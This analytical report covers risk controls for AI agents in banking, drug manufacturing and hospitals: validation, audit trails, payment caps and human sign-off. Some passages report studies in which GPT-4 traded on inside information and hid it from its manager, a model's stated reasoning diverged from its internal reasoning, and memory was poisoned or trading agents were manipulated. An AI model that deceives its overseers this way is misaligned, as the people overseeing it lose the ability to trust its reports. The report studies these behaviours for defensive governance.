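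### Changes and vendors

Ordinary change control works well for changes that a bank's own staff make to an agent, provided they know what counts as a change. The agent's instructions, its tools and the documents it consults all affect what it does. The way the bank delivers the same information can also matter. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's model recommended several different albums over 300 runs when they gave it the user's nationality in a separate message, but only one when they put the nationality in the question itself or an uploaded file. Moving the refund policy from a message into a file should therefore go through review, even though an engineer could reasonably regard it as tidying up.

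The bank may have to repeat its 3,000 trials after a material update to the language model. With four updates a year at 500 hours each, this would take 2,000 hours, roughly one employee's working year. It would take less time to run the same disputes through the old and new versions and have people judge only the ones on which the agent acts differently. If it acts differently on 150 of the 3,000, the review takes 25 hours.

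This works only if the bank can still run the old version, so it needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the vendor to give notice before retiring it. The bank also needs to add some new test disputes each time, because developers who see the same ones four times a year will start adjusting the agent to pass them, and customers will have found new things to complain about.

If the vendor changes the model without notice, change control never starts. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest that the bank's software could regularly query the vendor's system for the version it is running. That would catch only updates the vendor labels, so a bank might also run the same few hundred disputes through the model every night and look for changes in the results.

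In vendor review, a bank might try to reduce its dependence on one supplier by having a second company's model check the first one's decisions. If each model misses 1% of bad payments and their errors are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. If they miss the same payments, the second model adds nothing, and both still miss 1 in 100. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The bank would have to measure how often the two models' errors overlap on its own disputes before relying on the second model.

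Several agents built on the same model have a similar problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show mathematically that adding more agents doesn't dilute the risk from a fault in a model they all share. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity, and their numbers are illustrative. Five clean reports on agents that share a language model therefore give a validator less assurance than five clean reports on unrelated scorecards.

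### Agents that pass their checks one at a time

Banks usually validate one model at a time, and the Santander researchers show how this can miss a problem that appears only when many models' decisions are taken together. They simulated 200 automated credit decision-makers and two groups of applicants who were equally likely to repay. One group had short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness were less certain. Each decision-maker subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from an applicant's score.

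Suppose both applicants have an estimated score of 0.5 and the penalty is 0.3 times the uncertainty. The researchers set uncertainty at 0.30 for the applicant with a long history and 0.65 for the one with a short history, so their final scores are 0.41 and about 0.31. If the multiplier rises to 1, the scores fall to 0.20 and −0.15. The check tested only whether each decision-maker treated applicants with the same final score the same way, and all 200 passed throughout.

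In the simulation, losses across the loan portfolio gradually made the decision-makers more cautious. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points without any check failing. Adding a monitor for the overall gap kept it at 5.2 points. The monitor restricted the most extreme tenth of the decision-makers and corrected for any excess.

Monitoring was unrealistically easy because the monitor could measure the gap immediately and had data on everyone's group membership. The decision-makers were simple formulas, so the result applies as much to scorecards as to agents built on language models. But US fair-lending law already concerns a lender's overall pattern of decisions, so a bank's compliance staff have a reason to run the portfolio-wide comparison that its model validators might omit, if someone tells them which agents affect lending.

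### Limits in place of tests

Defenders of existing practice can answer much of this by saying that validation was always partial. Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that validation of generative AI can't be as exhaustive as for older models. He told Risk.net that the aim is to identify and manage its particular risks. He would support validation with human review and a library of approved prompts. He says he based his recommendation on testing, but kept the results confidential. Approved prompts could work for a tool that only employees use, but they help much less with the refund agent, because its customers write whatever they like.

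Limiting what the agent may do is a stronger answer. Nagaraj and Lee express expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times how far the damage spreads. Testing provides evidence about the probability, while limits directly reduce the severity and spread. The agent that handles 5,000 disputes a day may make up to five serious errors a day. If each error can cost $5,000, the bank could lose $25,000 a day. A $50 cap on each payment would reduce that loss to $250. To support that figure by testing alone, the bank would have to show an error rate below 1 in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 trials without a serious error.

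The cap has to be in the payment software. Writing "never pay more than $50" in the agent's instructions is weaker, as the album experiments illustrate. Without any instruction, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 82% to 90% of runs. After Garcia-Lorite and Merino told it that the user disliked the album, the model still named it in 4% of runs at the two higher randomness settings. At the lowest setting, it did not name the album in any of 50 runs, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 6%.

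Traditional validation also works well for a cap in ordinary software. The same input always gives the same result, so a tester can try $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01, then a hundred payments of $50 to the same person, and learn nearly everything about how the cap behaves. The last test matters because a limit on single payments doesn't prevent many small ones. *Belief at Risk* (Dixon, 2026) goes further and gives the language model no authority to act. The model only estimates how likely various market conditions are, and separate formulas turn those estimates into investment decisions. The case study uses US share prices, so it doesn't show how the design would work for payments.

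Dixon also proposes measuring a control's effectiveness by the percentage drop in incidents after its introduction. If unauthorized actions fall from 100 a year to 20, the control is 80% effective. This measure needs to be adjusted for the number of cases the agent handles. If the agent handled half as many cases in the second year, incidents per case fell by only 60%. When errors are so rare that the bank sees two one year and one the next, the estimate mostly reflects chance.

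Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, not detection, works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the action in time, but a delay can sometimes make that possible. If a bank holds each large refund for 24 hours, staff can cancel a payment that would otherwise be irreversible. An email with a patient's diagnosis can also wait in a queue for an hour, but the delay helps only if someone or something checks the queue.

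Limits do little to stop an agent from failing to act. The refund agent can refuse every lawful claim from customers who write poor English without exceeding its $50 cap. The hospital's agent can leave out cardiology visits without using any permission it shouldn't have. The bank and the hospital still need tests to find errors like these, but they need fewer when the errors are common. If the hospital's agent misreads one discharge note in ten, a reviewer who checks 29 randomly chosen notes against the calendar has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

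## Can data lineage and audit records show what an agent did?

A reviewer who finds that the hospital's agent left out a cardiology visit still doesn't know why the agent made the error, or which other patients missed appointments for the same reason. To find out, the reviewer needs records of what the agent read and did. Banks, drug makers and hospitals already keep more records than most organizations, but regulators designed those records for other purposes.

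### What the three industries record

Banks keep data lineage, a record of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that banks' computer systems couldn't give them a broad view of their risks. In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded with principles known as BCBS 239. If a large borrower collapses, the board should quickly learn how much the whole banking group has lent to it. Anyone who doubts the total should be able to trace it back through each system to the original loans.

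Drug makers must show that nobody has tampered with the data behind a medicine. Their audit trails follow 21 CFR Part 11, the US rule on electronic records. The rule also requires each electronic signature to show who signed, when, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Inspectors expect data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous (recorded as the work happened), original and accurate, or ALCOA for short. If a technician repeats a failed purity test until it passes and deletes the failures, the audit trail should expose the deletions.

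Privacy law requires hospitals to keep access logs. Each entry is tied to a user's unique identifier, so the logs are good for catching a nurse who reads a neighbour's file.

An agent weakens that last check even when the log is complete and accurate. The nurse stands out because she had no reason to open that chart, but a booking agent may open 3,000 charts a day as part of its job. If someone tricks it into opening one more and passing on the contents, that access will look routine in the log. Part 11 audit trails have a similar weakness because they can attribute an entry to the agent's account without showing who or what prompted it.

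### How much of banks' lineage exists

Banks can extend data lineage to agents only if they already have it. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) reports how supervisors rated 31 of the world's largest banks on each principle, based on data from June 2022. More than six years after the deadline, only two banks fully complied with all the principles, and no principle had full compliance from all 31.

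The banks' data is probably better than those figures suggest. Most banks fully or largely complied with the principles, and "largely" means that only minor work remained. The previous report, in 2020, had found no fully compliant bank. But several banks still lacked complete data lineage, and progress had almost stopped. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites an analysis by the accounting firm PwC in which the average rating, on a scale of 1 to 4, rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. Part of the reason may be that inspections became stricter and uncovered more problems.

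The Basel Committee has not published a newer count, but its newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) describes lineage as still challenging for banks. It attributes this to old systems, scattered data and the work of keeping lineage up to date as the systems change.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has found similar weaknesses in the euro area. *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), from its annual supervisory review, covers 105 banks and reports persistent problems with how they gather and report risk data. These problems accounted for 20% of the new measures the ECB imposed on banks' governance and risk management. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the 2026 review found cybersecurity and information technology deficiencies at 92% of banks. This is little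 evidence about data lineage, but it is relevant to how far anyone can trust an agent's logs, which sit on the same banks' systems.

A bank with perfect data lineage under BCBS 239 could still lack a record of most of what an agent did. The principles cover the data that goes into risk reports, and an agent does much of its work before that data exists.

### Following one changed credit limit

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to handle requests for higher credit card limits. On 3 March, a customer with a $4,000 limit uploads payslips showing an income of $60,000 and asks for as much credit as the bank will allow. The agent searches for the bank's lending policy, but the search returns last year's version, which allows limits of up to 20% of income rather than the current 15%. The agent sets the limit at $12,000 instead of $9,000. In the autumn, the customer stops paying, and an internal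 auditor asks why the limit exceeded the policy.

The card system shows that the agent's account changed the limit from $4,000 to $12,000 at 10:02. The bank's lineage traces the new figure into its risk reports, where it adds to the total credit that customers could draw. The document archive has the payslips, and the policy library has the current policy. The agent correctly applied an old document, but from these records the auditor would reasonably conclude that it broke the 15% rule, and might ask engineers to rewrite its instructions. The bank should remove the old document from the search tool, because otherwise the agent may keep making the same mistake however well its instructions are written.

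To find the real cause, the auditor needs seven things. Systems differ between banks, but existing ones typically hold only part of each:

| What the bank must keep | What existing systems usually hold | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The customer's request | The bank's standing instructions to the agent, as worded that day |
| Model version | The name of the product the bank bought | The exact version and settings in use at 10:02 |
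| Retrieved documents | The payslips and the current policy | Which version of the policy the agent read |
| Tool calls | The change to the limit | The agent's searches, failed attempts and the values it sent |
| Permissions | The agent's access rights today | Its access rights on 3 March |
| Identity acted for | The agent's own account | The customer or employee for whom it was acting |
| Approvals | The approver's name and the time, if the change needed approval | What the approver saw before agreeing |

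A drug maker's records would probably better show which documents its agent used, because its procedures carry version numbers and effective dates. A hospital's access log would show which charts its agent opened, but not which lines of a discharge note led the agent to make a booking.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to agents that trade shares, asking whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from the records alone. The records would need to include time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between the order and the intent behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies reviewed recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Researchers most often kept the inputs and the agent's reasoning, which are the easiest to capture, and seldom kept approvals. The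 survey's coding is provisional, and it covers only research systems, so banks' own systems may keep more.

The law doesn't clearly require banks to fill these gaps. Ren and colleagues cite a US rule that requires securities brokers either to store electronic records so that nobody can alter them or to keep an audit trail that can recreate the originals. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Neither rule makes clear whether an agent's instructions, retrieved documents and reasoning are records that a company must keep. Six months may also be too short, since the customer in the example stopped paying later than that.

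### Finding the other customers

Once the auditor knows about the old policy, the bank has to find everyone else it affected. Suppose the old policy stayed in the search tool for three weeks, during which the agent decided 6,000 requests, and the search returned that policy for 450 of them. If the bank recorded what the agent retrieved for each request, staff can recheck just those 450 decisions, which would take 75 hours at ten minutes each. Otherwise they have to recheck all 6,000, which would take 1,000 hours.

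Losses wouldn't reveal most of the affected customers, because most people with an overly generous limit pay their bills. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers manipulated a team of trading agents. In at least half of the successful attacks the team lost no money, so an auditor who looked only into losing trades would have overlooked many manipulated decisions.

The search is harder when an agent saves notes for later use. The bank's agent might write "limits may reach 20% of income" and rely on that note for months. The old policy would then appear in the record of the first decision but not in the records of later ones. Even if engineers removed the policy document, the agent could still rely on the note. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues cite, false information that researchers planted in a trading agent's memory persisted across sessions. A bank therefore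 has to log every time an agent writes or reads a note. None of the designs in the survey recorded which stored information each later decision relied on.

Some of the evidence may be held outside the bank. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that no single organization controls the whole development of a language model, so an audit trail has to work with partial information. When several agents work together, possibly for different companies, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping the trail coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. A bank whose agent hands work to a vendor's agent would need a contract that identifies who runs that software.

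### Why a complete log may not explain the decision

Even if the bank kept all seven items, the auditor might still misunderstand the decision. Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the log might contain the sentence "The customer's income supports a $12,000 limit under current policy." A language model produces that sentence the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that it describes what led to the $12,000 limit, even though it reads like an explanation.

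A survey by Ren and colleagues includes several cases in which a model's stated reasoning didn't match what drove its actions. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 played a trader under pressure to perform and received inside information that it could not legally use. In most runs it bought shares based on that information anyway, and it usually concealed this in its reports to its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, but the survey also covers a live contest in which six leading models traded with real money. In one test there, a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. In a study of financial classification, models' explanations of which inputs mattered didn't match the inputs that drove their answers. An agent's reasoning can still suggest where an auditor should look, but the survey concludes that the auditor should treat it as a claim to test.

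An agent may decide differently when an auditor reruns a decision to check it. The survey describes a study that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable but gave the right answer only 20% to 42% of the time. Leading models repeated themselves between 50% and 96% of the time. An auditor who reruns the credit decision once and gets $9,000 can't tell whether chance, a newer model version or a changed document caused the difference.

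Reruns are more informative if the auditor changes one thing at a time. If the agent sets a $12,000 limit in 18 of 20 runs with the old policy and in 1 of 20 with the current one, the policy version almost certainly affected the limit, even if the agent gave other reasons. This method works only if the bank recorded the inputs and can still run the same model version. If the vendor has retired that version, the auditor can only test how a different model would have behaved.

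Long records are also hard to read. On Who&When, a 2025 test that uses records of failed tasks by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%, according to Ren and colleagues. Newer models may do better, but an investigator with every step on file could still pick the wrong one. In the credit case, the agent's last step, changing the limit, went as the agent intended. The search several steps earlier caused the error, though the search tool reported no fault.

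### What researchers have measured about tracing

Engineers already trace software to find out why it is slow or broken, and little is lost if they edit those traces or delete them after a week. An auditor needs records that still exist a year later and that nobody can change unnoticed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) calls this the gap between observability and auditability. It argues that harm comes from a sequence of actions, so a system has to preserve the order in which the agent retrieved documents, the software checked its rules, people gave approvals and the agent acted.

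A hash chain can expose tampering with a log. Software computes a short digital fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards, so the bank should regularly send the latest one to somebody outside the team that runs the agent. Even then, the chain can't show whether an explanation was true when the software logged it.

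This protection adds little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement in which a hash-chained log added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. If the credit agent takes 20 steps for each of its 6,000 requests, its log grows by about 61 megabytes over the three weeks. The documents it reads, at 200 kilobytes per request, add 1.2 gigabytes, which is still little for a bank.

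Privacy may limit logging more than storage does. A log that copies every payslip or discharge note becomes another collection of sensitive data that the organization has to protect and eventually delete. The organization could instead log each document's version number and fingerprint, as long as its archive keeps every old version.

The same paper describes how an auditor could trace a forbidden action by a long-running agent. Such an agent periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary because the language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. A summary may omit a rule, such as one requiring a manager's approval for limits above $10,000. If the system stores the rules in force separately, the auditor can compare them with the summaries to find when the rule disappeared. A log of tool calls alone would show only that the agent stopped asking for approval.

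The tools for this are still incomplete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing, found that existing systems often record an agent's sources or tool calls but rarely connect them with its memory, its claims and the work of other agents. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the whole chain from source to action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports 617 security findings in six prominent open-source projects as a sign that many agent systems lack the basic security that trustworthy records require, though a bank may run its agents on better-protected software. The paper also found that investigators can recover some of the information about who was responsible even when the usual logs are missing, which may help companies that have been running agents without proper records.

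### Repairing an action and stopping it

All of these records describe what an agent has already done. They help a bank correct the 450 limits, but correcting a limit doesn't recover money the customer has spent. If the customer with the $12,000 limit buys something for $11,000 at 10:40, an audit in the autumn can only help the bank understand its loss. An automatic alert at 10:07 would give the bank half an hour to lower the limit. The Singapore Consensus recommends running such alerts on audit data. For this to work, the log must reach the monitoring software within minutes, and someone or something must act on the alert.

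Software can prevent the change only by checking it before it takes effect. *Auditable Agents* treats detection, enforcement and recovery as separate mechanisms and argues that no single one is enough. It reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action and recording it in a tamper-evident log before it runs. Over 20 steps, that adds about a sixth of a second.

Ren and colleagues describe a design in which a trading agent can only propose an order. Ordinary software then checks the agent's identity, its mandate and any approvals, and issues a single-use permission for that order. They tested the design with 36 unauthorized actions. An agent without these checks accepted all 36, and an agent with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20. The design with separate checks accepted none, and it let through all eight legitimate orders. The test used few cases, and the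 designers chose them, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would fail in a bank.

A check like this would have stopped the $12,000 limit only if it compared the policy the agent read with the current one. The agent had permission to change limits, and the amount may have been within its authority. To compare the policies, the software needs the lineage of the decision before the decision takes effect.

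The OCC's framework mentions both uses of data. In Morrison Foerster's summary, data governance may cover lineage, prompts, outputs and logs, while performance monitoring may include watching a system in real time for rare events that could do serious harm. If a bank's staff piece lineage together by hand after an auditor asks for it, the bank can use it to repair damage afterward, but that is too slow to stop the agent at 10:02. The bank's software would have to produce the same information in a fraction of a second.

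## Does required human sign-off catch an agent's mistakes?

Software can block only the actions that somebody thought to write a rule against, so organizations also ask people to approve what their agents produce. US drug makers must do so by law. In April 2026 the FDA enforced this requirement against Purolea Cosmetics Lab, the company that received the warning letter on AI that Drapeau had described. Purolea made homeopathic products in Livonia, Michigan, including remedies labelled for shingles and genital herpes.

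According to FDA's letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), Purolea told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. The agents had written its product specifications, its procedures and the master production records that set out how to make each batch. When the investigators pointed out that Purolea had shipped drugs without the process validation that the law requires, the company replied that it hadn't known about this requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

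The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but the FDA told it that if production resumed, an authorized person in the quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent used for good manufacturing practice (GMP) work. The FDA also advised the company to have a qualified consultant audit the whole operation, and asked how it would verify that its drugs still on the market and within their expiry dates met specifications.

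In its *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*, the consultancy The FDA Group describes the Purolea letter as the first it knows of in which the FDA directly addressed AI in drug manufacturing. The FDA was able to cite this new kind of failure under an old rule, and inspectors found it in a three-day inspection, but they arrived only after Purolea had shipped its products.

The Purolea case is much weaker evidence about well-run companies. Investigators also found insects, filth and leaves in the building. The company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes, and its quality unit hadn't made sure anyone reviewed batch records before release. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), didn't think the FDA objected to drafting with AI. She thought the trouble at Purolea was that "no one knows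 enough to know what AI is telling you is wrong."

A missing review is also much easier to find than a poor one. Suppose Purolea had employed a quality manager who signed everything the agents wrote but also didn't know that the law requires process validation. The investigators would have found a full set of signatures, and the products would have been no safer. Measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes requires giving them work with known mistakes and counting how many they find.

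### When reviewers see wrong advice

Most studies of whether people catch an AI's mistakes use doctors, because researchers can choose cases with a known diagnosis and compare doctors' decisions with and without AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 pairs of answers that doctors gave to the same questions with and without a language model's help. The help made them more accurate overall. But when a doctor's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. That estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%).

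The model also cited sources, and the physicians said whether each one supported its answer. When they found no support, they accepted 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 8% of the wrong advice. When they thought at least one source supported the answer, they accepted 77% of the correct advice and 65% of the wrong advice. Seeing support in the citations was therefore associated with more trust but less ability to tell good advice from bad. The citations may not have caused all of the difference, since physicians who already found an answer plausible were probably more inclined to see support for it.

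An agent can easily cite a real source for a mistaken decision. One bank's agent set a $12,000 credit limit after reading a real lending policy that allowed 20% of income, but the bank had already replaced that policy. If an employee had asked for the agent's source, it could have supplied the document, and the employee would have needed to know the policy was outdated to catch the mistake.

An older experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,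 the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

The researchers had invented the product and its suggestions, and few hospitals would buy a tool that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A lower error rate could make reviewers better or worse at catching mistakes. People have more cause for suspicion when errors are frequent, and an employee who has just approved 500 correct refunds has little reason to examine the next one closely.

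The effect looks much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across an important threshold of 25% to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. But the 560 assessments include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the 7% doesn't measure how often experts resisted bad advice. Time pressure didn't make them give way more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

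Junior staff seem more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. In one simulated study it cites, 223 health professionals were much less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. Less experienced doctors may also benefit most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped them significantly but didn't help specialists, though biased suggestions reduced the benefit. A bank that buys an agent so that junior staff can handle difficult disputes may therefore be assigning review to the people least likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

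Explanations don't consistently reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. They can still be useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that an explanation can help a doctor verify why a diagnosis seems likely. But an agent's explanation is particularly risky for a reviewer in a hurry, because reading it feels like checking the work.

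A randomized trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, gives some reason to doubt that doctors simply copy AI. Some specialists had help from a chatbot and others didn't. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the first group's clinical notes look different, but a statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart. The specialists also met their patients, so they had evidence of their own. Still, the result doesn't show how they would respond to a bad assessment. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, their notes would look similar whether they copied it or not.

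Comparable experiments on bank employees seem to be scarce, and they may do better or worse than doctors. The nearest case from compliance work is the drug maker that Bhandari described, whose quality team approved an AI tool's risk ratings one by one for months without noticing that one site never received a "high". Each rating was plausible on its own. The fault was visible only to someone who compared many ratings, which the sign-off procedure didn't require.

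### Two thousand cases and five reviewers

Suppose a bank's refund agent handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them, or 20, wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, close to the rate at which the physicians resisted wrong advice. If they review every case, they catch 12 errors and miss eight. If they review a random 5%, they see 100 cases with one error on average, so about 19 of the 20 errors get through.

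Requiring review of every case can leave reviewers too little time to check each one properly. Five reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on cases have a total of 2,100 minutes. That gives them 63 seconds per case if they review all 2,000, or 21 minutes per case if they review 100. In 63 seconds, a reviewer can read the agent's summary and perhaps the complaint, but probably can't also open the attachments and check the customer's earlier transactions. Spending ten minutes on every case would take 333 hours a day and 48 reviewers, which might be enough staff to handle the disputes without the agent.

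The catch rate therefore depends on how the reviewers spend their time. Suppose a one-minute look catches 30% of errors and a ten-minute check catches 90%. The five reviewers could spend their day in these ways:

| Method | Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute on every case | 2,000 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Ten minutes on a random sample | 210 | About 2 | About 2 | About 18 |
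| Ten minutes on the cases that software ranks as riskiest, if these contain half the errors | 210 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Hastily reviewing every case stops more errors than carefully reviewing a random tenth, so people who defend full review have a point. Carefully reviewing the 210 riskiest cases stops even more, but only if the ranking is good enough that those cases contain at least seven of the 20 errors. The software may also rank a new kind of fraud as low risk, and then reviewers will never see it.

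Random samples are more useful for measurement. Over 20 working days, the 5% sample covers 2,000 cases with about 20 errors, of which reviewers who catch 60% will find 12. The bank might conclude that its agent has an error rate of 0.6%, when the true rate is 1%. It can correct the estimate by planting known errors among the cases. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the bank can divide the 12 real ones by 0.6 and get back to 20. (This assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.)

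Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two worked independently. If each caught 60% of errors independently, about three of the 20 would get past both, compared with eight for a single reviewer. But if the second reviewer can see that a trusted colleague has already approved the refund, the number may stay close to eight. The first reviewer may also take less care, knowing that someone else will check.

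### Sign-off as a reason to trust a weak system

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", he surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. The agency and its supplier can then blame a bad decision on the employee who approved it.

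The refund agent could follow the same path. The payments team asks to raise the agent's limit to $5,000. The risk committee hesitates because nobody has tested the agent against hidden instructions, but it agrees once the team promises that a human reviewer will approve every payment. The reviewer has 63 seconds per case, and no one has measured how well this safeguard works. When thieves get a few payments through, the bank finds the reviewer's name on each approval and arranges more training.

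Rules can also encourage organizations to substitute human review for some testing. Europe's draft Annex 22 would let drug makers test a model less when a person makes the final decision, but it would also require them to monitor how well that person performs.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification and evidence. He was writing about government, where algorithms may affect a person's liberty or welfare payments and the person can't take their business elsewhere. A bank making refunds has less at stake and more ways to limit the damage.

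His argument also holds only if the promise of review changes somebody's decision. If the bank would have raised the limit anyway, a tired reviewer who stops six errors out of 20 is better than none. If the committee agreed to the higher limit only because there would be a reviewer, the bank has to compare the six errors the reviewer stops with all the errors that the higher limit makes possible. The committee's minutes would usually show which happened.

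### What regulators would use instead

Some financial regulators also doubt human in the loop, the arrangement in which a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. The officials thought overall accountability was more important, and they wanted financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as the institutions would have done before they used AI.

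For the refund agent, this means an executive would answer for how disputes turn out, including wrongful refusals and payments to thieves. That would give the executive a reason to pay for tests, caps on payments and a faster alarm, which the employee with 63 seconds per case can't order. But accountability prevents mistakes through decisions like these. Naming an executive doesn't stop today's bad refunds, and a bank could write the name into a policy and change nothing else.

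Banks had already raised doubts about keeping a human in the loop. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings with regulated firms in late 2025 thought that agents challenged the idea, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the outcomes of whole systems. In February, a member of the Bank's AI Consortium, a group of people from finance, technology and research, thought that errors could become difficult to detect as firms used more AI. The member suggested that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time, rather than its outputs (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). According to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* for June, members observed that human in the loop may not be practical everywhere and proposed more wargaming,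 in which a firm simulates failures to see how its systems respond.

These were the members' opinions, not the central bank's policy. Many of the members work for companies that would save money if regulators stopped expecting a person to approve each decision. They may be right about the limits of review, but there is reason to ask whether their companies would spend the savings on the testing they recommend.

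The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, proposed in a June 2026 consultation that oversight should involve people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It listed several forms of oversight that firms could combine. With a human on the loop, a person steps in only periodically or when necessary, for instance when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated. With a human in command, people decide how much autonomy an agent has, set its guardrails and manage its overall effects. A firm can also have AI monitor the agent and alert staff, give staff a switch to halt the agent, and let customers appeal against its decisions.

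The Financial Stability Board (FSB) presents human in command as suitable for highly autonomous systems such as agents, and it expects that firms may need AI monitors as their number of AI uses grows. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes this as a move away from checking agents decision by decision, because that doesn't scale. That is only partly right, since the FSB would also keep human approval for high-risk actions. For agents that handle money, its suggestions include requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, and denying agents direct access to payment systems so that a person has to carry out the transaction. The refund agent would then approve small refunds alone, or perhaps only recommend them.

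Some of the substitutes have their own weaknesses. An AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots, especially if both run on the same language model. Members of the AI Consortium warned in February that switching off a faulty system might also stop payments that people depend on. The bank can reduce that danger by having employees take over when it stops the agent, but only if they still know how to handle disputes. Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026) reports that bank executives increasingly promote AI as a way to reduce their workforces. In May, the European Banking Authority was talking to national regulators about whether bankers were overseeing AI adequately, including in repetitive back-office work.

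The FSB also suggests investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, since they may be rubber-stamping. This works when errors are fairly common. In the example with 2,000 cases, reviewers who catch 60% of errors approve 99.4% of the refunds. Each of the five reviewers rejects two or three a day, so one who rejects nothing for a week is probably not paying attention.

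But if the vendor improves the agent until it makes only one error in 10,000 cases, the roughly 8,000 cases each reviewer sees in 20 working days will contain less than one error on average. Even a reviewer who still catches 60% of errors has a better than even chance of rejecting nothing all month. The bank then can't use the approval rate to tell a conscientious reviewer from one who clicks "approve" without reading, so it needs planted errors or some other test.

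### Where sign-off can work

The best argument for sign-off is that it establishes who is responsible. Purolea argued that its agent had never mentioned process validation. The excuse failed because the law requires a human quality unit to approve procedures. Without that requirement, the company could have blamed the software, and the developer could have pointed to its terms of use. A person who must sign off on a decision also has a reason to review it, provided they have time and won't be penalized for saying no.

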